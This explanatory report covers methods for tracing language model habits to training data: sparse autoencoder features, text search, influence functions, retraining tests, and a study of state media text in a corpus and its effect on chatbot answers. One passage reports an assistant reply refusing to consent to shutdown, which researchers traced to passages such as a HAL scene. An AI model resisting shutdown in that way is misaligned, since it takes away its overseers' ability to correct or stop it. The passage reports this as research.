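ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The W and b terms are the autoencoder's own weights, x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and each entry in z measures how active one feature is. The first part of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each token with few features. A larger λ makes it use fewer features.

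*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes autoencoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Those for the smallest model had about 16,000 or 65,000 features, with a training target of 80 or 160 active per token on average.

The features start without names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual way to name them. A language model receives texts that activate a feature strongly and others that do not, and proposes a concept that only the first group shares. To check the name, a language model then marks which further texts contain that concept, and researchers compare its marks with the feature's activity.

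Early work on a small model found features that responded to Arabic text and to citations in scientific papers. Later work found a feature for the Byzantine Empire that responded to passages in English, French and Spanish. An autoencoder trained on news headlines had a feature for "how to" questions and instructions, which is closer to a style of web writing than to a subject. None of these studies measures how dominant Reddit, Stack Overflow or any other named web community is inside a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

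### What a count of features depends on

A subject's number of features may not show how much the model trained on it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic first published in 2024, found a close relationship between how often a concept occurs in the data and whether it has its own feature. Larger autoencoders had features for rarer concepts. As a rough guide, an autoencoder would need around a billion working features to have one dedicated to a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

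The autoencoder's loss helps to explain this. Suppose a dedicated feature reduces the error by 5 units whenever its concept appears. If the concept appears once per thousand tokens, the feature lowers the average loss by 0.005, but if it appears once per million, the feature lowers it by only 0.000005. An autoencoder with a limited number of features will generally use them for concepts that lower the average loss more. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives a likely example from image data, attributing the lack of a feature for birds with purple underparts to the very small number of such birds in the photographs.

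This explanation refers to frequencies in the autoencoder's training text, which may differ from those in the model's. For Claude 3 Sonnet the two mixtures were very similar, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* acknowledges that the result therefore cannot show which one mattered. For other models they can differ considerably. For example, He and colleagues trained their Qwen3 autoencoders only on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. If these autoencoders had few features for forum arguments or jokes, that could be because FineWeb-Edu contains few of them.

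The text an autoencoder is trained on can strongly shape the features it learns. In examples listed by Peng and colleagues, autoencoders trained on news headlines learned features for cats, Hollywood and protests, while those trained on speeches in the US Congress learned features for the national debt, postal reform and North Dakota.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that a model may still have a concept when a feature for it is missing, because several related features can represent the concept together. A dominant language can also have fewer features of some kinds. Harrasse and colleagues trained their auxiliary networks on equal amounts of each language, to avoid favouring the main one, and looked for features active on a large share of a language's tokens. Dominant languages had fewer of these features than the others. The researchers suggest that English needs fewer explicit signals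 because it acts as the default output language. If that is right, ranking languages by this count would place the model's default near the bottom.

Features can also change when researchers train the autoencoder again. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on smaller samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The study paired their features and counted a pair as the same only if their directions were very similar. The table shows the share of features that passed this test for two common autoencoder designs, both applied to Google's Gemma-2-2B.

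| Training tokens | BatchTopK design | ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Even the autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the reference did, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that another autoencoder would find the same features. In one moderately similar pair of features, the one from the smaller autoencoder responded to medical topics such as cancer, while the one from the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code. A researcher counting features for medicine and programming would have got different totals from the two autoencoders.

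Ghosh and colleagues also describe earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data, but from different random starting points, learned substantially different features. Later research qualifies this result, finding that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and fall into reproducible groups. A claim that a model has a "Stack Overflow feature" would be more convincing if the feature appeared in several autoencoders with different starting points and training texts.

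### From recognising a source to preferring it

If such a feature did appear reliably, it would show that the model can recognise Stack Overflow text, but not that it tends to write in that style when the prompt leaves the choice open. Recognising the text helps the model predict how it continues, even if the site supplied only a small part of the corpus. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats the features of a sparse autoencoder as detectors without known labels, and a detector can respond to something that the model rarely produces.

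To find out whether a feature affects output, researchers change its activity while the model is writing. The simplest method adds a multiple of the feature's direction d to the model's vector at each token:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative α weakens it. In the best-known demonstration, which Peng and colleagues mention, Anthropic strengthened a chatbot's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the chatbot brought up the bridge in all its answers.

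The closest experiment to a test of defaults concerns natural languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) strengthened features for particular languages while a model generated text without a prompt, which made the text more likely to be in the chosen language. When the model wrote code, the comments and quoted text changed language, but the syntax stayed in English. Stronger interventions changed the language more often but also produced more incoherent text, so the results of very strong interventions may reflect damage to the model more than its habits.

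Harrasse and colleagues got a similar result when they switched off the late-layer features of one language and added those of another. The right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but usually needed further adjustments to reach the top. The features evidently only partly control the choice of language.

Researchers disagree about how well this kind of steering works. In a large comparison, Peng and colleagues found that asking for a concept in the prompt, or training the model on examples that contain it, worked better than strengthening the matching feature. *Steering LLMs?* argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple methods. If steering a feature has little effect, the habit may not depend on that feature, or the researchers may have chosen a poor feature or the wrong strength.

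Weakening a feature can show whether a model's existing habit depends on it. Strengthening a feature doesn't show this, even when it changes what the model writes. The chatbot kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after researchers strengthened a feature, but that is no evidence that it favoured the bridge beforehand. To test a preference for Python, researchers could give a model coding requests in plain English, weaken the features that respond to Python, and count how often it uses each programming language. They would also need to weaken some unrelated features, to check that any change was not just the result of general damage to the model.

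A clear drop in Python use would show which part of the model the habit depends on, but not which documents created it. To learn that, researchers still have to vary the training data, as Harrasse and colleagues did with English, or trace the behaviour to particular documents.

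## How can a preference be traced back to documents, and how reliable is the trace?

Researchers use several methods to connect a trained model's behaviour to its training documents. They use each method to answer a different question, so a result from one can't replace a result from another.

| Question | Method | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the corpus contain these words? | Text search | Whether the model learned the behaviour from those documents |
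| How would the behaviour shift if this document counted slightly more? | Influence functions and other gradient methods | Whether the estimate holds for large changes to the data |
| How does the behaviour differ without this source? | Retraining on different data | Which documents within the source mattered |

### Searching for the model's own words

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-search tool that compares a response from one of the Allen Institute's OLMo models with everything the model trained on. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, this is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes 4.5 seconds to process a typical response of about 450 tokens. It is fast because its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so it can look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary.

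The tool first finds the longest stretches of the response that appear word for word in the corpus. It measures the rarity of each stretch by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens, and keeps the rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. For each stretch it keeps, it fetches up to ten documents, picking at random if there are more. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to shared uncommon words. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the top-ranked document at 1.82 out of 3 on average.

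The search covers every stage of training, so it can show at which stage a phrase was available to the model. In one example, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and the tool found a line of the model's calculation in the post-training data.

Habits are harder to trace this way. A line such as "import numpy as np" occurs in so many programs that the filter for rare stretches would probably drop it. Even if it didn't, ten random documents would reveal little about the rest. The underlying index can also count every occurrence of a phrase, which would be more useful here. The counts could show how often code in a corpus imports pandas and how often it imports Polars, but not how much either influenced the model.

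Code is also difficult to trace, partly because an OLMoTrace match can contain a full stop or line break only at its end, a rule that suits sentences better than programs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, which rarely contain a changed name. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many unrelated programs.

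When a model makes a choice, the text that matches training documents may also be mostly outside the choice. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgments by OLMo 2. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision, presumably in part because decisions are short. But even a perfect match for the decision would not explain why the model made it, since the corpus surely contains the words for the opposite decision too.

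Liu and colleagues warn against treating a document that matches a model's output as the cause of that output, or even as support for what the model wrote. A document can also affect the output without sharing a phrase with it.

### The influence function

Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s. To derive the formula, let L(d, θ) be the loss on document d for a model with weights θ, and let J(θ) be the average loss over the whole corpus. If document d receives a small extra weight ε, training minimises J(θ) + ε L(d, θ). At the minimum, the slope of this total is zero:

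∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(d, θ) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry for each weight in the model. As ε rises from zero, the weights have to shift to keep the left-hand side at zero. Differentiating with respect to ε gives the rate of that shift:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

Now let f(θ) be a number that measures the behaviour of interest. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

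influence of d on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

The last term, ∇L(d, θ), is the direction of weight change that makes the model worse at predicting the document. Training moves the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss on the whole corpus curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, allows large shifts where the loss is nearly flat and only small ones where moving the weights would quickly raise the loss on the rest of the corpus. The first term, ∇f(θ), is the direction that strengthens the behaviour. The superscript T means multiplying each entry of ∇f(θ) by the matching entry of the weight shift and adding the results, so a document scores high if it pushes the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour.

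A positive score means extra weight on the document raises f. Many papers instead define f as the model's loss on a test example, so a positive score means the document worsens the model's performance on that example.

The formula is easy to check by hand for a model with a single weight. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents, 900 with a Python program and 100 with a Rust program, and the model's only weight θ is the logarithm of the odds that it writes Python. Training produces odds of 9 to 1, so θ is 2.20. If f is θ itself, the formula gives each Python document an influence of 1/0.9, or 1.11, and each Rust document an influence of −1/0.1, or −10. Adding one more copy of a document corresponds to an ε of 1/1,000, so an extra Python document should raise θ by about 0.001 and an extra Rust document should lower it by about 0.01. Recalculating θ from odds of 901 to 100 and 900 to 101 confirms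 both predictions.

One Rust document has nine times the effect of one Python document because Rust is rare. The scores of all 1,000 documents also add up to zero, since 900 × 1.11 equals 100 × 10. This is true of any model at the minimum of its training loss, because the documents' gradients cancel there and giving every document the same extra weight changes nothing. An influence score therefore describes how a preference would move if the data changed, not how much of the existing preference a document supplied.

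### Why the inverse needs an approximation

Nobody computes this formula exactly for a large model. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, and the work of inverting it grows with the cube of their number. For a model with 7 billion weights, the table would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which large models generally do not. Away from a minimum the loss can curve downward in some directions, and the formula breaks down. Researchers therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G, a related table that never has downward curvature, and add a small number λ along its diagonal to keep the inverse stable:

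influence ≈ −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ)

Here, I is the identity matrix. An older method, LiSSA, approaches the result through repeated small corrections, often thousands, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Most recent work on large models uses EK-FAC or something close to it. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds the layer's table from two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full table would have 256 trillion entries, while the two small tables have 16 million each. EK-FAC then uses measured gradients to correct the scale in each main direction.

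The remaining computation goes into the documents' own gradients. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) note that ranking a whole corpus for a single output would take about as much computation as pretraining, so they scored a sample of 5 million documents instead.

### Giving a preference a gradient

The formula needs an f that changes smoothly when the weights change. A count of Python programs among 100 responses doesn't, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count the same. Probabilities do change smoothly. For programming languages, a researcher could take many coding requests, add the start of a reply to each, and stop just before the language label on the code block. The preference for Python over Rust is then

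f(θ) = average over requests x of [log p("python" | x) − log p("rust" | x)]

A value of 2.2 means that the model is typically about nine times as likely to write the first label as the second. Comparing labels is better than comparing whole programs, because a program's probability also depends on its length and how well the model has learned the language. A document's influence on the difference is its influence on the Python label minus its influence on the Rust label, so if a document makes every code block more likely, most of that effect cancels out.

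Outputs carry no label naming their subject, so to trace a preference for a subject, a researcher can sample many outputs from a topic-neutral prompt and compute the gradient of each output's log probability. Setting the gradient to zero for outputs on other subjects and then averaging over all the outputs estimates the gradient of the subject's share. The estimate will be noisy if the subject is rare.

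### Adding up by source

Researchers can compare sources by adding up the influence scores of the documents from each source. If a large tutorial site supplied 1,000 documents with an influence of 0.002 each on the preference for Python, and a small forum supplied ten with an influence of 0.05 each, the site's total would be 2 and the forum's would be 0.5.

| Source | Documents | Influence per document | Total |
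|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial site | 1,000 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| Forum | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The tutorial site has four times as much influence as the forum overall, but a single forum thread has 25 times as much influence as a single tutorial. A list of the most influential documents would therefore show only forum threads.

Adding the scores is valid for small changes in weight but fails for large ones. In the one-weight model, removing one Rust document raises θ by about 0.01, so adding the scores predicts that removing all 100 would raise θ by 1.0 and Python's share of the output from 90% to 96%. Python's share would actually reach 100%, because no Rust would remain.

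Adding the scores also gives the wrong total when documents overlap. If the ten forum threads are copies of one thread, each score estimates the effect of removing one copy while the other nine stay in the corpus, so the sum doesn't predict the effect of removing all ten. Some methods also divide each score by the size of the document's gradient to keep a few unusual documents from topping every ranking, but the scores then no longer add up to a predicted effect. If a study scored only a sample of documents, researchers also have to scale each source's total to the source's full size.

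### What influential documents contain

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made influence functions practical for large language models by applying EK-FAC to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model studied this way before had been a vision model with 300 million. One of the replies it traced was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages, including one about bishops in colonial America, only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the ship's computer, Hal, is reluctant to part from the crew, and another described a man close to death in the desert. These shared a theme with the reply but few of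 its words, so a text search would have missed them.

Grosse and colleagues found that a small share of passages had unusually high influence scores, but the total influence was spread over a great many. Typical behaviour therefore did not seem to come from memorising a handful of documents. A passage lost nearly all its influence when its key phrases appeared in the reverse order. They searched only part of the pretraining corpus, so more influential passages probably exist.

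Ruis and colleagues asked each of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions. They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematics questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although some of the missing answers and intermediate steps were elsewhere in the sampled documents.

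For mathematics questions, the influential documents instead showed how to do that type of problem. Those for questions about the slope of a line included a JavaScript function for calculating a slope from two points. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that had different numbers, but documents rarely helped with more than one factual question. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge. They acknowledge that the models might instead rely on rare documents that the sample missed, but consider this less likely because the top documents were so clearly relevant. If a preference for Python works in a similar way, its sources would include many programs that don't closely resemble any of the model's outputs.

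Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues removed the need for sampling in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4 and compressed the gradient of every passage to about 65,000 numbers, which they could store and reuse for thousands of questions. They then compared their method, TrackStar, with plain BM25 search on 5,415 facts. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while TrackStar was better at finding those that made the model more likely to answer correctly.

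The two lists differ because a model can reach an answer without having read it. Some of the influential passages strengthened the model's expectations about a type of relation, a common name or a frequently mentioned place. For example, a model could complete a sentence about which country Carleton College is in by drawing on text about other American colleges. As the models grew and trained on more text, the influential passages more often stated the fact, and the gap between the lists narrowed. This is compatible with the shift toward abstract themes that Grosse and colleagues saw, because in both studies the larger models depended less on shared wording and more on relevant content.

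Chang and colleagues also showed that a small test can easily overstate how well a method works. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, scored 0.401 out of 1 at ranking a supporting sentence near the top when there were 300 wrong candidates for each fact. It scored 0.001 when tested against the full set of 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute the low score to technical choices that TrackStar changes, but developers of other methods may not have run the harder test.

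### Changing the data to check a trace

An influence score predicts how a model would behave if it had been trained on different data, and retraining can check that prediction. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model for each set of documents was impractical for Chang and colleagues, so they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the answer. This shows the passage's effect at the end of training, but not what the model would have been like if trained without it.

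Attribution scores can be tested fully on small models by retraining them without some of the data. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) reports such tests on a network with 110,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits. The method's scores had a correlation of only about 0.02 with the effect of removing one example and retraining, although no other method in the comparison did better. The correlation was about 0.49 on a test called the linear datamodeling score, which retrains the model on many random subsets and checks whether the summed scores predict the results. Removing one example probably changes a model less than the randomness of training does, so a method can be nearly useless for single documents and still give some information about groups. The second result is the relevant one here because a source is a group of documents.

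In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced a part of the model instead of its output. They focused on induction heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If B followed A before, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. They replaced f with a measure of how well a head does this and restricted the formula to the head's own weights. They then reran part of the training of four small models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, on altered data.

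Withholding the highest-scoring passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those passages made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen passages made little difference. Many of the influential passages were repetitive text such as XML data and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting scientific papers. This evidence is stronger than a ranking alone because the researchers changed the training data and compared the effects with those of random passages.

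However, the heads eventually reached a similar strength whether the researchers withheld the passages or repeated them. In one run, the heads continued to develop even with 95% of the passages masked. The corpus as a whole therefore produced the ability, and the influential documents affected how quickly it appeared. A preference could behave the same way, so a researcher who removes the top documents has to train the model long enough to see whether the preference returns. Chen and colleagues also count only a document's direct effect on a head, not effects that pass through earlier parts of the network. Their work applying the method to individual features was preliminary.

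Min, Chen and Li (2026) address the problem of adding scores directly. Their method, which they describe in *GRASP*, predicts how useful a whole group of documents will be for a benchmark. In simplified form, the prediction is

value of a group = Σ aᵢ − λ‖Σ uᵢ‖²

where aᵢ is the individual score of document i, uᵢ is the direction in which it pushes the model's weights, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The second term penalises overlap. If two documents each push with a length of 1 in the same direction, the squared length of the combined push is 4. If they push at right angles, it is 2. A group of near-copies therefore receives a lower value than an equally relevant group of varied documents.

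To test the method, Min and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model many times on different subsets of a web corpus and checked whether it ranked the subsets correctly. Across five benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.361, compared with 0.174 for the best alternative method and 0.051 for BM25. The table shows the correlations on a set of science questions by the share of the data each subset kept.

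| Share of data kept | Adding individual scores | GRASP |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.292 | 0.516 |
| 50% | 0.285 | 0.503 |
| 80% | 0.165 | 0.490 |
| 90% | 0.254 | 0.447 |
| 95% | 0.065 | 0.279 |
| 99% | 0.210 | 0.210 |

With only 20% of the data kept, simple addition tended to rank the subsets in the wrong order. With 99% kept, the two methods tied, as the theory predicts for small changes. The comparison somewhat overstates GRASP's advantage, because its own individual scores are weak. Added up without the correction, they averaged 0.086 across the benchmarks, about half the score of the best rival. Even a correlation of 0.361 is modest; it would help a developer choose between many subsets, but it is too low to support a confident statement about one source.

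### The dispute over reliability

The most serious criticism is that influence functions do not estimate what they were derived to estimate. Grosse and colleagues concede that earlier researchers found a poor match between the scores and the results of retraining neural networks. In reply, they cite later work that reinterpreted the scores as estimates of a local quantity, namely how the finished model would respond to a small adjustment that keeps it near its present state. EK-FAC matches that quantity about as well as much slower methods do. Grosse and colleagues did not test whether the local quantity reflects what happens over a whole training run, and they expect it to miss abrupt changes in what a model learns. A preference that formed early in pretraining could well be such a case.

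Ruis and colleagues ranked fine-tuning examples by influence, removed the top ones and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of examples at random or with a simpler gradient method. The rankings can therefore be useful even if the individual influence scores are wrong. But fine-tuning is far shorter than pretraining, so the test does not show that rankings of pretraining documents are equally good.

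Some researchers avoid assuming a finished, settled model by following the training run step by step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a basic mismatch in these trajectory-based methods. Their formulas assume plain gradient descent, but developers train almost all modern models with AdamW, which adapts the size of each weight's step using a running record of past gradients. To measure the error, the team dropped an example from one training step, reran the rest, and compared the real change with the estimate.

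Correcting the formula for AdamW raised the rank correlation from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest of three learning rates. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step, and larger moves make the approximation less accurate. The errors also accumulate over later steps, so the estimates are least reliable for documents used early in a long run. Deng and colleagues did not test any run close to the length of full pretraining, the longest kind of training run.

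Researchers also leave out parts of the model to save computation. Grosse et al. and Ruis et al. included only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and ignored the attention layers, which move information between tokens. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) tested this shortcut on a tiny model with under 2 million parameters in those layers. EK-FAC's accuracy score fell from 0.612 with both kinds of layer to 0.523 with feed-forward layers alone.

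That paper also extends influence functions to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned. This matters for preferences because a method that scores only pretraining documents will always list pretraining documents, even if a preference came entirely from post-training. Ruis and colleagues generated their answers with fine-tuned models but scored only pretraining text. To trace an assistant's default language, a researcher would also have to score the post-training examples and separately audit the reward signals, which aren't documents.

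In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper without new experiments, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that attribution should instead be judged by whether it improves decisions about training data. A ranking applies only to the run that produced it, but if researchers can work out which property made the top documents useful, they can select new documents by that property and see whether the next model improves. They say their position would fail if such criteria did no better than low-compute filters given the same total computation, including the computation spent on attribution.

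Coalson and colleagues studied toxic output from a small model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxicity reduced it by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Without these removal tests, the document ranking would have looked plausible. The document scores had mixed together toxic passages, common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When the researchers scored individual tokens and discouraged the model from learning the worst of them, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its earlier level.

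This standard guards well against lists that are merely plausible, but it suits developers better than people who want to explain a habit. Attribution could correctly identify why a model favours Python and still be a less efficient way to choose data than a simple filter. Matlin and colleagues recognise that a change to the data may also work for a reason other than the one that inspired it. They also point out that an estimate for one kind of change, such as removing a document, giving it less weight or replacing a whole mixture, does not carry over to the others.

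### Tracing a preference for a language or forum

None of these studies traces a model's default programming language, or a habit of writing like a particular forum, to training documents. Ruis and colleagues come closest, because they also sorted the influential documents by source. For the mathematics questions, Stack Exchange documents appeared among the top-ranked documents about ten times as often as expected from their share of the sample, and documents from other code sources about twice as often. This is good evidence that a forum can have more influence than expected from its size.

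However, this result concerns the probability of particular answers to mathematics problems, not a choice that the prompt left open. Stack Exchange also includes mathematics sites, so the effect may not come from programmers. The pattern was similar among the lowest-ranked documents, which made the answers less likely. Forum text therefore had strong effects in both directions, so counting the top documents does not show the net effect.

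Min and colleagues also tested competence, and grouped their scores by type of web page. Pages that resembled informative articles had positive value for answering science questions, while notices, support pages and FAQs had negative value. Chang and colleagues released a tool for browsing the passages that influenced their model's output, some of it open-ended text. The tool could at least suggest where a recurring subject comes from.

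Researchers could properly trace a preference in an open model with existing methods. They could measure the preference for the "python" label over the "rust" label across many requests, score a sample of documents from every stage of training for their influence on it, and sum the signed scores for each source. They would then retrain small models without the highest-scoring source, varying the replacement text between runs, and count the languages in the output. If the preference is spread across documents as widely as the behaviours that Grosse and colleagues examined, removing any one source may barely change it. Adding a source instead of removing one takes less compute, and researchers have done this with state media by continuing pretraining on a chosen set of documents.

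## What does the state media study show about sources and answers?

*State media control influences large language models*, a May 2026 *Nature* paper by Waight, Yang and colleagues, traces news text scripted or selected by the Chinese state from a training corpus to the answers of commercial chatbots. Only one of the paper's six studies changes what a model trains on.

| Study | What the researchers did | Evidence about training data |
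|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched an open corpus for state text | Direct count |
| 2 | Asked commercial models to complete phrases typical of state text | Indirect sign of exposure |
| 3 | Continued an open model's pretraining on state text | Experiment |
| 4 | Asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English | Correlation |
| 5 | Repeated study 4 with real users' questions | Correlation |
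| 6 | Compared answers about 37 countries | Correlation |

Studies 4 and 5 are experiments on prompts, because the researchers varied the prompt language and kept the question the same. Since they did not vary the training data, the studies provide only correlational evidence about it.

### State text in an open corpus

Study 1 uses CulturaX, a corpus that combines the multilingual version of C4 with several editions of OSCAR. Its Chinese part contains 189 million documents. Waight and colleagues compared these documents with two collections of state text. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

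They compared documents by their five-word sequences:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the number of times sequence i occurs in each document. A similarity of at least 0.2 counted as a match. If no sequence repeats within a document, a web page with 1,000 sequences and an article with 250 must share 100 to match. A match therefore requires a lot of shared wording, but the page doesn't have to reprint the whole article. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs. Among those with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant judged that 86% involved copying, and the other judged that 95% did.

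About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate. The higher figures matter more for a model's answers, because a model answering a question about a Chinese leader draws mainly on text about Chinese leaders.

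State text is about 12 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia when both are counted by shared wording. By that measure, Wikipedia accounts for 0.13% of the documents. The paper's most quoted figure, about 41 times, overstates the gap because it counts state text by shared wording but Wikipedia pages by web address.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were on other sites, which had copied the articles or used the same official phrases. A developer who blocked every state outlet's site would still leave most of this text in the corpus.

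### Phrases that commercial models complete

The developers of commercial models might have filtered out such text, so Waight and colleagues tested whether the models had memorised any of it. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state text from the rest of CulturaX, and 993 that were typical of the rest. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a completion as memorised if it matched the real ending, allowing for small differences such as punctuation.

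The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for ordinary phrases. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were also harder to predict, so lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the result.

The researchers deliberately chose common phrases, which models memorise most easily, so these percentages do not show what share of state media the models have memorised. A completed phrase also cannot identify the page it came from. For example, a model could have learned one of the memorised phrases, a slogan about Xi's thought and the "Four Consciousnesses", from any of the sites that repeat it. The researchers also tested randomly chosen short passages from heavily reprinted articles, and report that the finding held.

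### Adding the documents to a model

For the causal test, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023 that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining separately on three sets of documents:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, similar in topic, year and length
- other Chinese web pages from CulturaX, similar in length

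The researchers saved each model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every saved version the same post-training on English instructions. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training.

After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government in nearly 80% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but had weaker effects. The comparison news covered similar topics in the same years, so subject matter alone cannot explain why the scripted articles had a stronger effect. The way they were written probably contributed.

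The change could be large, as the answers to "Is China an autocracy?" show. The original model and the one trained on ordinary web pages both answered that China was autocratic. The model trained on unscripted state news answered that it was not, and described a hybrid system. The model trained on scripted articles answered that China was a democracy.

The training also affected answers in other languages, most of all in traditional Chinese and Japanese and less in Korean. Traditional Chinese shares the most tokens with simplified Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English answers shifted less than Chinese ones, so the researchers expected commercial models trained on state text to answer differently in the two languages.

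The amount of text in this experiment is realistic, since 6,400 documents is only about 0.2% of the number that matched in CulturaX. The concentration is unrealistic, because every added document was a scripted article, whereas only about one in 61 Chinese documents in CulturaX matches. The articles also came at the end of pretraining, and documents seen late in training tend to influence a model more than earlier ones. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They acknowledge that they do not know how closely this setup resembles commercial training. They also ran the experiment on Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024 and is likewise far behind current models.

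The 80% figure also doesn't measure how much each answer changed, because a slightly more favourable answer counts as one win, the same as a complete reversal.

### The same question in two languages

In study 4, nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English. The researchers translated the answers into one language, and the assistants did not know which was the original. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time on questions about China, and 52.8% of the time on other subjects, which is about what guessing would produce.

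The researchers then used language models as judges for a larger set of questions. The table shows how often the judge preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt when the question was about China.

| Model | Chinese prompt gave the more favourable answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

Claude Opus scored the answers from both Claude models and GPT-4o scored those from both GPT models, so bias in the scoring models could have affected the results. Waight and colleagues corrected the estimates using a sample of human ratings, and the results barely changed. For several of the models, Chinese prompts also produced more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea. Answers about the United Kingdom and the United States showed no clear pattern.

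Study 5 used questions that people had actually asked about Xi or the Chinese Communist Party, instead of questions written by the researchers. Of these, 822 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. However, only about 1.7% of the Chinese-language conversations in WildChat opened with a request about Chinese politics, and about half of those requests were for essays or other written work.

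### Thirty-seven countries

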